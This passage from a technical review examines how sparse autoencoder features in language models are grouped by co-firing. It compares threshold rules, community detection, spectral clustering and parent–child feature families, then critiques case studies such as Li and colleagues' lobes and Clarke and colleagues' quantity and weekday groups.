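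As a further check, the team ran a method that needs no threshold. It maximises modularity, a score for how far the edges inside groups outnumber those expected by chance. They report that it recovered the same four groups and gave 94.3% of the retained features the same label. It isn't clear which features this percentage covers. At the 0.35 threshold, 97 of the 258 retained features have no group, so agreement could not exceed 62% if those counted as disagreements. No whole number of features out of 258, or out of the 161 with a group, rounds to 94.3%. The matching rule was also lenient because it paired each modularity group with the component it overlapped most, so two modularity groups could match the same component. The check suggests that chaining did not create the four groups, but it can't reveal a problem with the filter or the choice of scenes because both methods start from the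 same correlations.

The 97 features left over are more than a third of those that passed the filter. One likely reason so many were left over is that phi has a lower maximum when two features fire at different rates. The retained features fire on between 0.5% and 47% of scenes, and a pair at these extremes cannot have a phi above 0.08 even if the rare one fires only where the frequent one does. Some of the 97 may be specific versions of a broad feature inside one of the four groups. Comparing the firing rates of grouped and ungrouped features would be a quick test of this, as would repeating the cut with phi divided by its maximum for each pair.

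### Capping the largest group at 200 features

Clarke and colleagues set the threshold so that the largest component has at most 200 features. A binary search can find this threshold because the largest component never grows as the threshold rises. The search starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if the largest component is still too big or to 0.25 if it isn't, and keeps halving the remaining interval. Ten steps narrow the threshold to an interval about 0.001 wide. The output is a set of groups small enough to inspect, plus many isolated features.

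The cap is convenient, but the data give no reason to choose 200 over 100 or 500. Using it assumes that no real group has more than 200 members. It also means that the largest component determines the threshold for the whole graph, which is how the start-of-text marker in Gemma-2-2b pushed the threshold so high. The day and month features have no connection with that component, yet its size determines whether "May" stays with the other months.

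The cap also doesn't adjust to the width of the SAE. Clarke and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features, so 200 features are 26% of the smallest SAE and 0.4% of the largest. They found that groups become smaller as SAEs become wider. Some of that trend may come from the cap, because the search can produce a different threshold for each SAE.

A component of fewer than 200 features also isn't necessarily a sensible group. In the driving study, the largest component has 238 features at a threshold of 0.20, so the rule would raise the threshold just enough to bring that component down to 200. Left turns, right turns and straight driving might still be joined together in it.

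Neuroscientists face the same problem when they group parts of the brain by correlated activity. *A small-world of weak ties provides optimal global integration of self-similar modules* (2011) analysed brain scans of 16 people and found that, as the threshold falls, the largest component grows in jumps, each time it absorbs a whole module that had formed separately. If the graph of SAE features behaves the same way, one edge might increase its largest component from 150 features to 400, and the cap would in effect set the threshold just above that jump.

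*Hierarchical organization of functional connectivity in the mouse brain* (2016) makes the more general objection that tracking only the largest component misses splits in the others. The paper instead raises the threshold through every measured correlation in turn and counts all the components each time.

### A fixed value or a fixed share of pairs

The driving study's threshold of 0.35 is a fixed value, and such values do not transfer well from one dataset to another. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare tokens, correlated neuron activations over 1,000 contexts and kept edges with an absolute correlation above 0.1. With 1,000 samples, the correlation of two unrelated neurons typically differs from zero by about 0.03, so about 0.16% of unrelated pairs would pass by chance. Even this small share can matter, because a random graph tends to develop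 a giant component, one that contains a large share of all nodes, once the edge probability times the number of nodes exceeds 1. *Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies* (2011), a critique of thresholds in network research, sets out this result from the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi. At 0.16%, the limit is about 640 neurons, above which connected components would probably group neurons that have nothing in common. The neuron study avoided this particular problem by using a community detection method instead.

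Keeping a fixed share of pairs works with any score, whatever its scale. For their SAE with about 65,000 features, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues kept the top 1% of pairs by normalised mutual information. The resulting graph is very dense, because 1% of about 2.1 billion pairs is about 21 million edges, which connects each feature to roughly 655 others on average. The same 1% of the driving study's pairs would be only 332 edges, or an average of 2.6 per feature. Averaging one edge per feature in a 65,000-feature SAE would require keeping only about 0.0015% of pairs.

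At 655 edges per feature, connected components would almost certainly put most of the SAE's features into one group. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues ran the Leiden community detection algorithm on the graph and dropped communities with fewer than four features, leaving 814. Keeping a large share of pairs makes sense only if a second step like this then divides the graph.

The choice of threshold can matter a lot even with a stricter definition of a group, as in an example from genetics. *Threshold selection in gene co-expression networks using spectral graph theory techniques* looks for paracliques, sets in which nearly every gene has an edge to nearly every other. A top-1% rule set the threshold at a correlation of 0.65 and produced a paraclique of 154 gene transcripts. A rule based on the eigenvalues of the graph's matrix set it at 0.83, where sixteen smaller paracliques overlapped with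 the large one. The largest of the sixteen had 54 members, all from the 154. Paracliques exclude long chains, so a stray edge can't explain the single large group at 0.65.

### The level that shuffled data would reach

Another way to choose the threshold is to shuffle the firing records, which removes any real link between features, and set the threshold above the scores that remain. An undated LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, does something close to this with an SAE for Gemma 2 27B that has about 131,000 features. Its edges come from a regression that predicts each feature from a few others, not from plain correlations, and its threshold applies to the number of resamples, out of 30, in which an edge appears. The post pairs each resample with a run on data in which every feature is shuffled separately.

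| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 resample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 resamples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 resamples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 resamples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 30 resamples | 302 | 0 |

About 96% of the edges that appeared at least once could be due to chance. Requiring edges to appear at least twice lowers that share to 3.5%, which is a strong reason to check shuffled data before choosing any threshold.

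Removing chance edges does not stop chaining. The 302 edges that appeared in all 30 resamples connect 227 features, and 98 of those features still form a single component. The post reports that the smaller standalone components were mostly coherent. For example, one had nine features for possessive pronouns and another had nine for forms of "to be". But many communities inside the large component had a member that did not fit.

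In the driving study, shuffled data would give little guidance on where to set the threshold. With 106,360 scenes, the phi of two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.003, and few of the 33,153 pairs would exceed 0.02. The thresholds of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40 are all far above that. The edges at 0.20 are real correlations, but they still connect slow driving with fast driving. Shuffling gives a lower limit for the threshold, and in a large sample that limit can be much too low to separate features into groups.

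A graph that looks structured is also weak evidence of organisation in the system under study. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019) applies a threshold to normally distributed data and obtains networks with a giant component and short paths between nodes, which a researcher could easily mistake for signs of such organisation.

### Staying connected, or staying the same

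Some neuroscientists choose the threshold by a rule nearly opposite to the 200-feature cap. They lower the threshold from the strongest edge until the largest component contains every node, or a chosen share of them, as *A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2017) describes. This deletes as many edges as possible without breaking the network apart. *Graph analysis and modularity of brain functional connectivity networks* (2017) tested this rule on synthetic networks with known groups and added noise. Several community detection algorithms recovered the most information about the true groups at the highest threshold that kept the giant component connected.

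That result doesn't apply to connected components, which would by definition form one group at such a threshold. It also depends on every node belonging in the network. An SAE has many features that don't consistently co-fire with any others, and one such feature is enough to lower the threshold to the weight of its strongest edge. In the driving study, 20 features were outside the large component at 0.20, so the rule would give a threshold below 0.20.

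The last option is to look for a range of thresholds over which the groups stay the same. In the five-feature example, the groups {A, B, C} and {D, E} exist only for thresholds above 0.36 and up to 0.38, a range of 0.02. The groups {A, B}, {C} and {D, E} last from there to 0.50, a range six times as wide. A researcher who tried only 0.37 would therefore report the least stable grouping.

Deciding how long a range must be to count is partly a matter of judgement, but shuffled data can help. *Organization and hierarchy of the human functional brain network* (2017) plots the number of components against the threshold and looks for plateaus. It keeps only plateaus more than four standard deviations longer than the average plateau in randomised data, which leaves 23 threshold values. So many stable values suggest that a brain network has structure at several scales, and there is no obvious reason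 why an SAE should have only one. For example, a threshold that separates cooking from law may be too low to separate baking from frying.

Persistence seems the best of these rules for connected components, since it tests the groups themselves, while a cap or a percentage tests only the size of the graph. The number of components can stay constant while one group splits and another falls below the minimum size, so it is safer to track which features are in each group, as Gagvani and colleagues did between 0.35 and 0.40, but over the whole range of thresholds.

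Even a persistent threshold, such as 0.35, treats a pair at 0.349 as unrelated and a pair at 0.351 as fully linked. *Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies* argues against cutting edges this way. Thresholds often sit where the network grows fastest as the threshold is lowered, and there noise may determine which nodes and edges appear. Keeping the scores as edge weights avoids the cut, but it requires a grouping method other than connected components, which cannot use weights.

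## Finding subclusters with community detection, spectral clustering and parent–child trees

Unlike connected components, other clustering methods use the scores themselves and weigh all the pairs between two groups before joining them. They resist chaining better, but each has a setting that affects the number of groups, and most return groups even when the data contain none.

### Single against average linkage

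Hierarchical clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until only one remains. Single linkage scores two groups by the most similar pair of features between them, which produces the same groups as a correlation threshold. Average linkage uses the mean similarity of all pairs between them.

The two rules give different results for the five-feature chain from the previous section, in which only neighbouring features are correlated:

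| Join | Score under single linkage | Score under average linkage |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, and D with E | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C with {A, B} | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| {A, B, C} with {D, E} | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Under average linkage, the last join scores only 0.06 because five of the six pairs between the groups have a correlation of zero. Any cut between 0.06 and 0.19 therefore separates {A, B, C} from {D, E}. C joined {A, B} at 0.19, but its average score with {D, E} is 0.18, so a few more shared tokens could move it to the other group. The method never undoes a join, so an early decision this close affects all later joins.

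Average linkage also breaks up hub-and-spoke groups, such as Clarke and colleagues' days of the week. If seven day features each have a correlation of 0.40 with a hub and zero with one another, the first joins the hub at 0.40, the second at 0.20, the third at 0.13 and the last at 0.06. The weak joins in this real group have the same scores as the accidental join in the chain, so no single cut can keep the group together and also split the chain.

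### How a subcluster appears in a small group

In a hypothetical example, a threshold puts six features in one cooking group. Three fire on text about baking and three on text about frying. Each pair within a set has a phi of 0.5, and each of the nine pairs across the two sets has a phi of 0.2. At any threshold up to 0.2, all six features form one component.

Community detection looks for sets of nodes with unusually heavy edges among themselves. The most common score for a division is modularity:

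$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $W_c$ is the total edge weight inside group $c$, $K_c$ is the sum of its members' total edge weights, and $m$ is the total edge weight in the graph. The second term is roughly the share of weight that would fall inside the group if edges linked features at random. The resolution $\gamma$ sets how much this expected share counts, and a higher value gives smaller groups.

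Each cooking feature has a total edge weight of 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so $m$ is 4.8. Keeping all six together gives $Q = 1 - \gamma$. Separating baking from frying gives $Q = 0.625 - 0.5\gamma$, which is higher once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.75. At the usual setting of $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is 0.125 for the two subclusters and 0 for the single group.

If one baking feature and one frying feature happened to have a phi of 0.55, no threshold could recover the two sets, because any threshold high enough to remove that edge would also remove every edge inside them. The correct split would still have the highest modularity, about 0.08.

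However, modularity can merge the subclusters when the graph contains other features. Suppose it also has six law features, each pair with a phi of 0.32 and no links to cooking. The total weight doubles, which halves the weight expected between baking and frying, so $\gamma$ must now exceed 1.5 to separate them. At the default of 1, modularity returns one cooking group and one law group. This problem is called the resolution limit, and in a graph of 65,000 features it can cause many small groups to be merged. One remedy is to run the method again inside each group.

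### Leiden and the resolution setting

A program can't try every division of a large graph, so it searches step by step. *Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction* (2025) describes the Louvain algorithm, which begins with each node in its own community. It then moves nodes one at a time, each into the neighbour's community that raises modularity most. When no move raises modularity, it treats each community as a single node and repeats these steps.

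Louvain sometimes produces communities whose members have few edges to one another. The Leiden algorithm prevents this by splitting each community into well-connected parts before the next round. The results of both algorithms depend on the order in which they visit nodes, so different random seeds can give different groups. *No Clustering, No Routing*, the study of neurons and rare tokens, ran Louvain 100 times and kept the division with the highest modularity. This guards against relying on one poor run, but it doesn't show how much the 100 divisions agreed. Counting how often each pair of features lands in the same group across runs would show which groups are stable.

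Leiden can also optimise other scores. *Learning latent progression states from spatial heterogeneity in uterine histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, gives the constant Potts model, in which the program minimises

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{ij}(A_{ij}-\gamma)\,\delta(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight and $\delta$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Every pair in a group must justify itself against a fixed price $\gamma$. Baking and frying separate when $\gamma$ is above 0.2, the score of the pairs between them, whatever else is in the graph. The drawback is that one price applies everywhere, and above 0.32 the law group falls apart.

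A resolution of 1 means different things under the two scores, so a resolution value is hard to interpret unless the paper also names the score. The tissue study sets $\gamma = 1$ on a graph whose edges all have weight 1. Under the formula above, putting a linked pair in the same cluster would then add nothing to the score, and putting an unlinked pair together would lower it, so no grouping could beat leaving every node in its own cluster. The study reports choosing this value to get a moderate number of clusters, which suggests that its software optimised modularity instead.

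The same study builds its graph by linking each item to its ten nearest neighbours, with no threshold. For SAE features, this would keep rare features in the graph even though their phi with frequent features can only be low. It would also give ten neighbours to features with no real partner. *Sparse Contextual Coupling Reshapes Diffusion Geometry in Multilayer Hypergraphs* (2026), which groups genes, handles such members after forming communities by dropping communities below a minimum size and, when interpreting the rest, ignoring genes with only weak links to their own community.

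Trimming doesn't help if the graph has no groups, since maximising modularity will divide even a random graph. In *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025) choose how much to trim and how to group the nodes at the same time, by looking for the combination that gives the shortest description of the data. Their method returns a single cluster when it finds no real structure. On synthetic data it recovered clusters under more noise and from fewer samples than standard methods did, and on gene activity in the human brain it found more stable clusters than the usual tool for such data. These results may not carry over to SAE graphs.

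### The 814 groups of the post-training study

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues ran Leiden community detection on the top 1% of feature pairs by normalised mutual information and found 814 groups of four or more features. These groups contain at least 3,256 of the SAE's roughly 65,000 features. One group covers text about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture and worship.

The number 814 depends on choices that have little to do with the model. A different resolution setting would have produced a different number, and the description of the grouping step doesn't give the setting used. The paper places the SAE at layer 24 in one passage and layer 20 in another, and names two different training mixtures, which makes the count hard to reproduce. Mutual information can also link frequent features that fire together less often than chance would predict, and the procedure doesn't filter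 these pairs out.

The groups were useful for prediction. The researchers computed how much more often each group fired on preferred responses than on rejected ones in their dataset. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences and measured how the groups' activity in its own responses changed. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. This is good evidence that the features track what the training data reward, but weaker evidence for the grouping, because arbitrary sets of features might predict the change too. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would test this.

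Their second pipeline groups features with k-means instead of a graph. It starts with a table of activations on 30,000 examples, rescales each feature's column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compresses the columns to 128 dimensions with a singular value decomposition. K-means then divides the features into a chosen number of sets around central points. After rescaling, the dot product of two columns is proportional to their Pearson correlation, so features that vary together end up near each other. For responses, the columns hold the difference in activation between the preferred and the rejected response, so features are grouped if those differences rise and fall together.

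Predictions from the second pipeline had an $R^2$ of only 0.58. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues expected a lower figure because this pipeline makes predictions for particular kinds of prompt, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data. The two numbers therefore don't show which clustering method is better.

### Spectral clustering with a chosen number of groups

Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of the score matrix to turn each feature into a point, so that features with strong links lie close together. With $A$ as the matrix of scores and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each feature's total edge weight, the usual version has four steps:

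1. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Use each feature's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates.
4. Run k-means on the points to get $k$ groups.

For the six cooking features, the smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.75. The first eigenvector has the same value for every feature, and the second is positive for baking and negative for frying, so $k = 2$ finds the two subclusters. If the graph also includes the six law features, $k = 2$ separates cooking from law, and splitting cooking into baking and frying requires $k = 3$.

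A common rule is to choose $k$ where the eigenvalues make their largest jump. With the law features included, the eigenvalues begin 0, 0, 0.75 and 1.2, so the rule gives $k = 2$ and misses the subclusters. It is safer to try several values, as *No Clustering, No Routing* did with $k$ from 2 to 8. Spectral clustering also assigns every feature to a cluster, including features with no real partners, and its standard form assumes non-negative scores. Phi and decoder cosine can both be negative, so a researcher has to decide how to handle those pairs.

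### Li and colleagues' lobes

In the best-known use of spectral clustering on SAE features, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that fire in the same text also have similar decoder directions. They used their block-level counts over 50,000 documents to compute five scores (simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi) for the roughly 16,000 features of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They then clustered the features with each score, without using the decoder directions.

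They called the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two groups, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, they ran the model on another 10,000 documents, found which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block, and compared the results across document types. They found the code and mathematics lobe with all five scores.

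Two tests compared the lobes with decoder geometry:

- They clustered the features a second time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well the two sets of labels agreed. The measure was adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.
- They trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, using 80% of the features for training and 20% for testing.

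Phi gave the best match in both tests. Its result in the first test was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled geometric cluster labels, and its accuracy in the second was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random decoder directions.

### What 954 standard deviations rules out

Chance alone could not produce such a figure if co-firing and decoder direction were unrelated in this SAE, even after trying five scores and reporting the best. But the figure doesn't measure how strong the relationship is, because standard deviations shrink as the number of features grows.

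A result of 954 standard deviations is compatible with quite modest agreement. By a rough calculation, if labels are shuffled among 16,384 features in two equal lobes, the adjusted mutual information typically varies by only about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two groupings would reach that score if they agreed on 64% of features, where chance would give 50%. With three equal lobes, 954 standard deviations would be about 0.07, and the exact value depends on the number and sizes of the lobes. Using mutual information also inflates the number of standard deviations, because mutual information grows with the square of the departure from chance. Measured by the share of matching features, the same result would be about 37 standard deviations.

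Shuffling also counts every feature as independent evidence. When a concept splits into ten features with similar directions that fire in the same documents, all ten count separately, although they largely repeat one another. Shuffling whole families of similar features together would be a stricter test.

Neither test shows that the lobes have natural boundaries. If features lay along a smooth gradient from code to conversation, spectral clustering would still cut it into two or three pieces, and those pieces would match the geometry. The random directions in the second test are also an easy baseline to beat, because they are spread evenly in all directions. Li and colleagues found that a few dimensions account for much more of the variation in real decoder directions than the others do.

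The relationship also appears in individual pairs. Features with more similar decoder directions had higher phi, although the effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12, perhaps because many early-layer features respond to a single token. Li and colleagues limit their claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale". This fits Bhalla and colleagues' test of nine features, in which decoder similarity could not sort colours, days and temperatures into their families. Decoder directions may be enough to separate code from English but not one small concept from another. Phi's match with the geometry is therefore a poor reason to use it for small groups.

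Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. The model could arrange related concepts in similar directions, or the SAE could create some of the pattern when it splits features. Both of their tests would give a positive result in either case.

### Feature families

The lobes are broad and sit side by side. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for small hierarchical groups, in which one frequent parent feature covers a general topic and several rarer children cover parts of it. They trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a whole text) of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. One family in an astrophysics SAE covers machine learning, with features for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

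The method starts from features whose automatic labels predict their firing well, and divides each co-firing count by the firing count of one of the two features:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

Apart from the tiny constant $\epsilon$, this is the share of feature $i$'s firings on which feature $j$ also fires. If a child fires on 50 abstracts, its parent fires on 1,000, and they share 45, the score is 0.9 from the child's side and 0.045 from the parent's. O'Neill and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

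1. They dropped scores below 0.1.
2. They built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest possible edges without forming a loop.
3. They pointed each edge from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
4. They started from each feature with no incoming edge and collected everything they could reach along the arrows as one family.
5. They removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in all, and merged families that shared more than 60% of their combined members.

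The tree suits this shape better than average linkage does, because children fire with their parent but seldom with each other. It shares the weakness of single linkage, since cutting a maximum spanning tree at a threshold gives exactly the connected components at that threshold. Like the overlap coefficient, the score has no correction for chance, so a feature that fires on 12% of abstracts would pass the 0.1 cutoff with every unrelated feature and become a candidate parent for all of them.

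| Abstracts | Features in the SAE | Median family size | Parent–child co-firing divided by child–child co-firing | Co-firing inside families divided by co-firing outside | Share of features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| astrophysics | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 36% |
| astrophysics | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 31% |
| astrophysics | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.0 | 24% |
| computer science | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 23% |
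| computer science | 6,144 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.33 | 30% |
| computer science | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% |

The astrophysics families look strongly hierarchical, while in the largest computer science SAE the children fire together nearly as often as they fire with their parent. But a parent that fires ten times as often as each child would give a parent–child ratio of 10 even if all the features were independent. Comparing the 10.99 with the ratio of parent to child firing rates would show how much of it comes from real hierarchy.

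GPT-4o also wrote a description of each family and predicted which abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between its predictions and the real activations was 0.59 to 0.76, below the 0.8 required for each individual feature to be included. Some families had a clear shared meaning, but O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-scoring ones as mostly spurious.

### No blocks in the decoder matrix

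O'Neill and colleagues also looked for groups in the decoder directions. They reordered the matrix in two ways, one of which Gao and colleagues had used to find two loosely separated sets of features in their own SAEs. If the features fell into separate sets that used different dimensions, the reordered matrix would show blocks along its diagonal. They found no meaningful blocks, although Li and colleagues had found that co-firing groups match decoder geometry.

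The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues tested whether a feature's direction helps to predict its lobe, while O'Neill and colleagues looked for visible divisions without using co-firing. A match on 64% of features would be overwhelming evidence in the first kind of test but would leave no visible blocks in the second.

The data differ too. The main division in Gemma-2-2b's lobes was between code or mathematics and English, and a collection of abstracts from one scientific field contains no such division. Each embedding also summarises a whole abstract, while Gemma's activations represent single tokens in context. Testing whether the families agree with decoder similarity, as Li and colleagues did for lobes, would show which explanation is right. Until then, the absence of blocks is weak evidence against geometric structure in these SAEs.

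### When a feature belongs to several groups

Leiden, spectral clustering and any single cut of a hierarchy produce a partition, which puts each feature in exactly one group. A partition is a poor fit for features that work in combination. In Templeton and colleagues' hypothetical example, a "large non-capital city" feature would combine with features for many different states, but a partition can group it with only one of them.

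Suppose the cooking group has a seventh feature, for heat, with a phi of 0.4 with each of the other six. At a resolution of 1, modularity is exactly 0.069 whether heat is grouped with baking or with frying, so the random order of the search determines which cluster it joins. A single run can therefore make heat appear to belong to frying alone. Running the method with many seeds would reveal the problem, because heat would switch between the two clusters.

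Curved concepts create the same difficulty on a larger scale. In synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs that let many features fire at once spread each shape over many redundant, overlapping features, a pattern they call dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports the same pattern in real network activations. Each feature covers a region of the shape, and neighbouring points share some of their features. For example, one feature in the temperature group responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Features in the middle of the range link to features on both sides, so partitioning too finely cuts the range at an arbitrary point.

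Some methods let a feature belong to more than one group. Feature families do, because a child can have two parents. If a feature for dark matter in dwarf galaxies has incoming edges from both "dark matter" and "dwarf galaxies", it appears in both families. Removing the parents and rebuilding the tree reveals more overlaps, because a tree without loops can include only a few of each feature's links.

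A simpler option is to keep the partition and add a table of memberships. For each feature, the researcher computes the average score with the members of every group and lists all groups above some minimum. With a minimum of 0.3, the heat feature would appear in both the baking and frying groups because it averages 0.4 with each. A baking feature that averages 0.5 with its own group and 0.2 with the other would appear only in its own.

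Methods that let groups overlap have their own problems. Very frequent features tend to join every group, so it helps to remove them first or use a score that corrects for chance. The number of groups also depends on how much overlap the researcher allows before merging two groups (60% for the feature families). An overlapping method can keep producing slightly different versions of the same group, and researchers can't check its output by confirming that the group sizes add up to the number of features, as they can with a partition.

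## What co-firing groups in language models represent

A grouping method returns lists of feature numbers, and a person still has to work out what each list represents. Clarke and colleagues did this for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, in an earlier study from December 2024. Their case studies examine individual groups text by text.

"Grouping Sparse Autoencoder Features That Fire Together" examines whether a researcher can interpret features one at a time. One label per feature is enough if features fire independently, but if a feature's meaning depends on which others fire with it, separate labels will be incomplete and sometimes wrong.

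### Most features have no strong partner

Clarke and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They studied layers 0 and 8 of GPT-2 Small and layers 0, 12, 18 and 21 of Gemma-2-2b. The GPT-2 SAEs use ReLU and the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, but the results were similar overall. After they removed the weak links between features, most features belonged to no group, and a small share belonged to groups that fire together more often than chance predicts.

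A second measurement fits this. It compared the number of active groups per token with the number of active features, counting a group as active whenever any of its members fired. If 30 features fired on a token in complete groups of five, only six groups would be active. In Gemma-2-2b the two numbers were close, so most features that fire on a token are either in a group by themselves or the only member of their group to fire.

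A feature that stands alone may still depend on other features, because standing alone means only that no partner scored above the threshold, and many of the weaker links the threshold removed may have been real.

### Fewer and smaller groups in wider SAEs

For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 features. As the width grew, the average pair of features fired together less often, fewer pairs did so more often than chance, and the average group shrank. The share of features in any group fell at first, then levelled off.

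Part of this is arithmetic. The number of features firing per token settled at about 30, which makes 435 pairs. An SAE with 24,576 features has about 302 million possible pairs, and one with 49,152 has about 1.2 billion, so the average pair would fire together a quarter as often in the wider SAE even if nothing else had changed. The fall in the number of pairs above the chance rate is better evidence, because the chance rate also falls with width. The shrinking groups are weaker evidence because of the 200-feature cap.

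Clarke and colleagues suggest that small SAEs have coarse features that must work in combination. A small SAE might have one feature for "red" and one for "circle", while a larger SAE has room for "red circle". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) provides some support for this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE, with 2,304 features, found directions very similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072, so many features of the first, larger SAE do seem to be combinations of features that a smaller one learns separately.

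Clarke and colleagues doubt that all groups would disappear in a wide enough SAE, as they would if that were the whole explanation. A wider SAE might give a word with several meanings more features, one for each finer shade of meaning, and these could still fire together when the text leaves the meaning open. They did not test whether the two kinds of group respond differently to width. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024), a talk abstract from two months earlier, reports that features fire together more than chance predicts even in large SAEs.

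### Reading a group with principal component analysis

To examine a group, Clarke and colleagues searched the SAE's training text for tokens on which at least one member fires. Each token then becomes a short list of numbers, one activation per member, and a group of five features gives points in five dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which those points vary most. If $a_t$ is the list for token $t$ and $\bar a$ is the average list over $n$ tokens, the program computes

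$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(a_t-\bar a)^\top$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues. A token's position on component $v_k$ is $v_k \cdot (a_t - \bar a)$, and plotting two components against each other gives a map.

Four made-up tokens show how this works with two features:

| Text | "some of" feature | "all of" feature | Position on the first component |
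|---|---|---|---|
| some of | 3 | 0 | 2.12 |
| many of | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| almost all of | 1 | 2 | −0.71 |
| all of | 0 | 3 | −2.12 |

Both features have a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is −1.25, which gives eigenvalues of 2.5 and 0. One component therefore accounts for all the variation, and it orders the texts by quantity. A third feature that fired at 5 on all four tokens would not change the map, because a constant feature adds no variance.

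The last step is to read the texts at the corners of the map and then those in between. This step depends on the reader's judgment. The map is also limited to tokens on which the group fires and to features in the group. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found that the strongest features on these tokens were often outside the group. This was less common in GPT-2 Small.

### "One of", "some of", "all of"

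The clearest case is a group at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature responds most strongly to a plain "one of". The others respond to "one of" with a stated total (as in "one of five members"), to "some of" and to "all of". The plain "one of" feature is a hub that fires in every case, and the others act as modifiers.

The meaning of a combination of modifiers follows from their separate meanings. The "some of" and "all of" features fire together on "most of". When the "some of" feature is stronger, the text tends to have a smaller amount, such as "many of", and when the "all of" feature is stronger, a larger one, such as "almost all of". No feature in the group stands for "most of" alone, so this is the study's best evidence that features combine to express something.

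The features for "one of" with a total and for "all of" fire together on "both of" and "each of", which Clarke and colleagues describe as an implied "all". But the search pattern they used to label these texts also matches "neither of" and "either of", which don't mean "all". All four phrases refer to a small set that the reader already knows about, so the group may track how a phrase picks members out of a set, with quantity as only part of that.

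The group also changes with the SAE. Clarke and colleagues found a similar group at layer 18, which suggests that the distinction persists through the model. But a sparser SAE for layer 12, with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, had a five-feature version of the group, with categories that were much more distinct and seemed to rely less on mixtures. Since the model is the same, at least some of the mixing comes from the SAE.

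### Days of the week and the missing space

The group for days of the week in GPT-2 Small comes from an SAE with 24,576 features at layer 0. GPT-2 Small has separate tokens for "Monday" with a space in front, as in the middle of a sentence, and "Monday" without one. Only the feature for that day fires on the token with the space, while the day feature and the hub fire at about equal strength on the token without it.

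On the PCA map, the days form rings in calendar order, and tokens with and without a space lie on different rings. The distance from the centre follows the strength of the day feature, and the feature is weaker for abbreviations such as "Mon".

The hub's role becomes visible only when it fires alongside the features for the other days. Its strongest examples are mostly "Tuesday", so on its own it looks like a duplicate of the Tuesday feature. This SAE needs eight features for the seven days in both forms, whereas an SAE that gave every token its own feature would need 14. Clarke and colleagues found other layer-0 hubs that seem to mark a change in the form of a word, such as "-ise" against "-ize", "-ist" against "-ism", and "German" against "Germans".

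The calendar order is harder to explain, because if each day feature fires on only one day, nothing in the activations places Tuesday next to Monday. The order must come from weak firing on neighbouring days, or from the decoder directions if the PCA ran on the rebuilt vectors $\sum_i f_i d_i$. The study describes its inputs as vectors made up of the members' activations, which could mean either the activations themselves or the rebuilt vectors.

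### Position inside a web address

A group of five features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires on the random-looking string after the slash in social media links, where most tokens are one or two characters long. On the map, single characters are arranged by distance from the slash. Four of the features each cover a different stretch of the string, and the fifth fires mainly on lower-case letters.

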